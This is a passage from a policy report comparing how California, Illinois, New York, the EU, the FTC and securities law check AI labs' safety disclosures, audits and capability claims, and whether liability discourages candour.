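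A developer can redact the documents that SB 53 requires if this is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. An attorney general would then have the original to examine later, which a private contract between a lab and an evaluator might not provide.

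California also protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation to the authorities. These employees are the most likely to know a lab's best estimate, and they can sue over retaliation themselves, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. However, late amendments removed this protection for contractors, whom labs may use for some of their testing.

### Illinois' annual audits

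Neither California nor New York requires an independent audit (Cooley, *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation*, 2026). From January 2028, Illinois will require every large frontier developer to hire an outside auditor once a year. The law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, gives the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer can require the auditor to read them on site and take no copies.

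The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the section on safety frameworks, which includes the ban on misleading statements. An auditor should therefore arguably compare a lab's public claims with its internal evidence. This would be the most direct legal check on shading in any of the three states. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

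Illinois has adopted only part of the remedy that worked for polluting factories in Gujarat. Under its law, a developer can't make an auditor's payment depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor. The law doesn't provide for a second team to recheck the auditor's work, and its penalties apply to developers, not to lenient auditors. It also doesn't define "financial interest", so it's unclear whether the term covers an auditor that earns large fees from selling a lab's products.

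The audit covers compliance, so the auditor doesn't have to rerun the lab's tests. A lab could make too little effort to elicit dangerous abilities and still pass if its own framework allowed this. (Illinois also requires developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments in a machine-readable format, which should at least make it easier to compare labs.)

### The EU's reporting duties

The EU's AI Act relies mainly on reports to a regulator. Its strictest duties for general-purpose AI apply to providers of models with systemic risk, who must test those models for dangerous abilities and secure them against theft. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. The experts who led the drafting of the accompanying Code of Practice assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties.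 In a statement included in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models might cross the threshold within a few years.

The Code is voluntary, and a provider can show in other ways that it complies with the Act. Meta declined to sign the Code in 2025 but must still comply with the Act. Signatories promise to assess each covered model before putting it on the market and to report their methods and results to the European Commission's AI Office. In their frameworks, they must also estimate when they will build a model in a higher risk category than any they already have, so a lab that says its models don't yet have a dangerous ability must tell the office roughly when it expects them to.

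*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) notes that the Code also calls for independent outside evaluators. A signatory can skip them if its model is similarly safe to one already assessed, or if it searches for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. The second exemption is understandable while there are so few evaluators, but it gives labs less reason to help the field grow.

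The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, if the provider intentionally or negligently breaks its duties, or gives "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information" in response to a formal request. Because incomplete information is covered, the Commission can also punish selective answers that a ban on false statements would miss. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, which is 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation.

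The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The information rule covers what providers tell the Commission, so a misleading launch chart would fall under the EU's general advertising rules instead.

### Advertising and investment law

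The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company whose advertising is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them. It doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. The FTC's authority covers benchmark scores and other capability claims that the new state laws leave out.

The FTC's case against Workado, a small software company, resembles a benchmark dispute because Workado presented good performance on a narrow task as a general ability. It advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that independent testing found the tool only 53% accurate on general text, and that the underlying model worked well only on academic writing.

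The FTC finalized a settlement in the case in August 2025. Workado had to stop making accuracy claims without reliable evidence, notify customers and report on its compliance for several years, but it didn't have to pay a fine. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim of this kind, but it can seek more than $50,000 per violation if the company later breaks the order. By the arithmetic above, these rules deter a second offence much better than a first.

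The FTC's inquiry into AI labs, reported in September 2026, could show whether it will apply the same standard to much larger companies. The inquiry doesn't establish that any of them misled customers. The FTC would have a harder case against a lab that reported a real test score and put the settings in a footnote than against Workado, whose claim was off by 45 points.

Securities law protects investors rather than customers. In 2024, the Securities and Exchange Commission fined Delphia, an investment adviser, $225,000 for claiming to use AI and client data in ways that it didn't. Delphia settled without admitting or denying the findings. The rules against misleading investors already apply to private companies, including AI labs, when they raise money.

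Going public adds to a lab's liability. Investors who buy shares in the offering can sue over a misleading statement in the registration document without proving that the company intended to deceive them. After listing, the company has to publish regular financial reports, and thousands of shareholders can bring a joint claim if a misleading statement inflated the share price. If a lab were worth $500 billion and correcting a misleading claim lowered its share price by 1%, shareholders would lose $5 billion. Only some of them could recover their losses, but the lab could still owe far more than any of the state penalties.

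Anthropic filed to go public around the beginning of June 2026 and was still preparing for its listing in November. Repeating a claim about faster research in its registration document would carry more legal risk than making it in a blog post. This gives Anthropic a reason to check its most impressive numbers carefully. It also gives Anthropic a reason to describe dangers it might play down in a launch announcement, because investors can't easily complain about a risk the company disclosed. But companies often respond by listing many general risks, and readers learn little from these lists about what the company thinks is likely.

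### Promises and optional verifiers

The White House Accord of September 2026 is voluntary and sets no penalty for a company that breaks its promise to work with outside auditors or evaluators. The FTC could still argue that breaking this promise is deceptive, since it has long treated broken public promises about privacy that way. The new state laws could also apply if a lab misleads people about how it manages catastrophic risk. In either case, a lab that made a vague promise would be at less legal risk than one that promised a specific kind of access by a specific date.

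California passed two further laws in September 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405. Kalkar and colleagues explain that under SB 813, an organisation can become a state-designated verifier by showing that it has expertise, independence and documented methods. Organisations that want to be verifiers must obtain this designation by 2028, but no developer has to use a verifier. AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029.

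California will approve verifiers but won't require labs to hire them, while Illinois will require labs to hire auditors without licensing those auditors. The two approaches would work better together. Approval like California's could help an Illinois auditor show its competence, and a legal duty to undergo audits would give California's verifiers customers who can't stop being audited because they dislike a result.

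Connecticut has started a pilot programme with up to five verifiers, and Virginia is studying whether to use them. In Congress, the proposed FRONTIER AI Act would require a federally licensed verifier to assess large developers every six months. A federal requirement could also spare labs from having to satisfy different auditors in each state.

### Does liability make labs say less?

A contributor to the LessWrong page *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* objects that the law's ban on misleading statements gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all. An honest lab could worry that a court will misunderstand it. The ban alone doesn't penalize silence, but a candid statement with a 1% chance of being wrongly punished by sanctions totaling $40 million would cost the lab $400,000 on average.

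The same worry can affect what labs let outsiders see. Charnock and colleagues write that developers may fear legal action if embedded assessors discover improprieties. They suggest agreeing in advance on how to publish findings and handle legal demands for information. This might make labs more willing to cooperate, but a lab that knows it has something to hide will still prefer to keep assessors out.

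Mandatory disclosure is the best answer to this objection. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, SB 53 requires it to publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Omitting these summaries carries the same maximum penalty as misleading people about them. A lab therefore can't avoid liability by saying nothing, and the good-faith exemption reduces the risk that it will be punished for an honest mistake.

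Labs are required to disclose only part of what they currently say. Interviews, forecasts and estimates of research speed are mostly voluntary. Anthropic said that its engineers were merging eight times as much code, and warned that this figure overstated the productivity gain. The statement was useful to outsiders, though a cautious lawyer might have cut it. But a lab that explained the uncertainty in its estimates of research speed would have a good defence.

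A lab's own safety framework also determines which assessments it has to summarise. All three states can penalise a large developer for breaking its framework, which could encourage labs to make vaguer commitments. Promising to test "as appropriate" is less risky than promising ten attempts per task.

New York has gone slightly further than California to prevent this. California's SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" subjects such as capability thresholds. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. New York's new office can also consider more reporting requirements. These might include the number of attempts per task or how much effort a lab put into eliciting an ability. If the office adopted these, a lab would have to publish the details readers need to judge a low score, even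 if its own framework didn't promise them.
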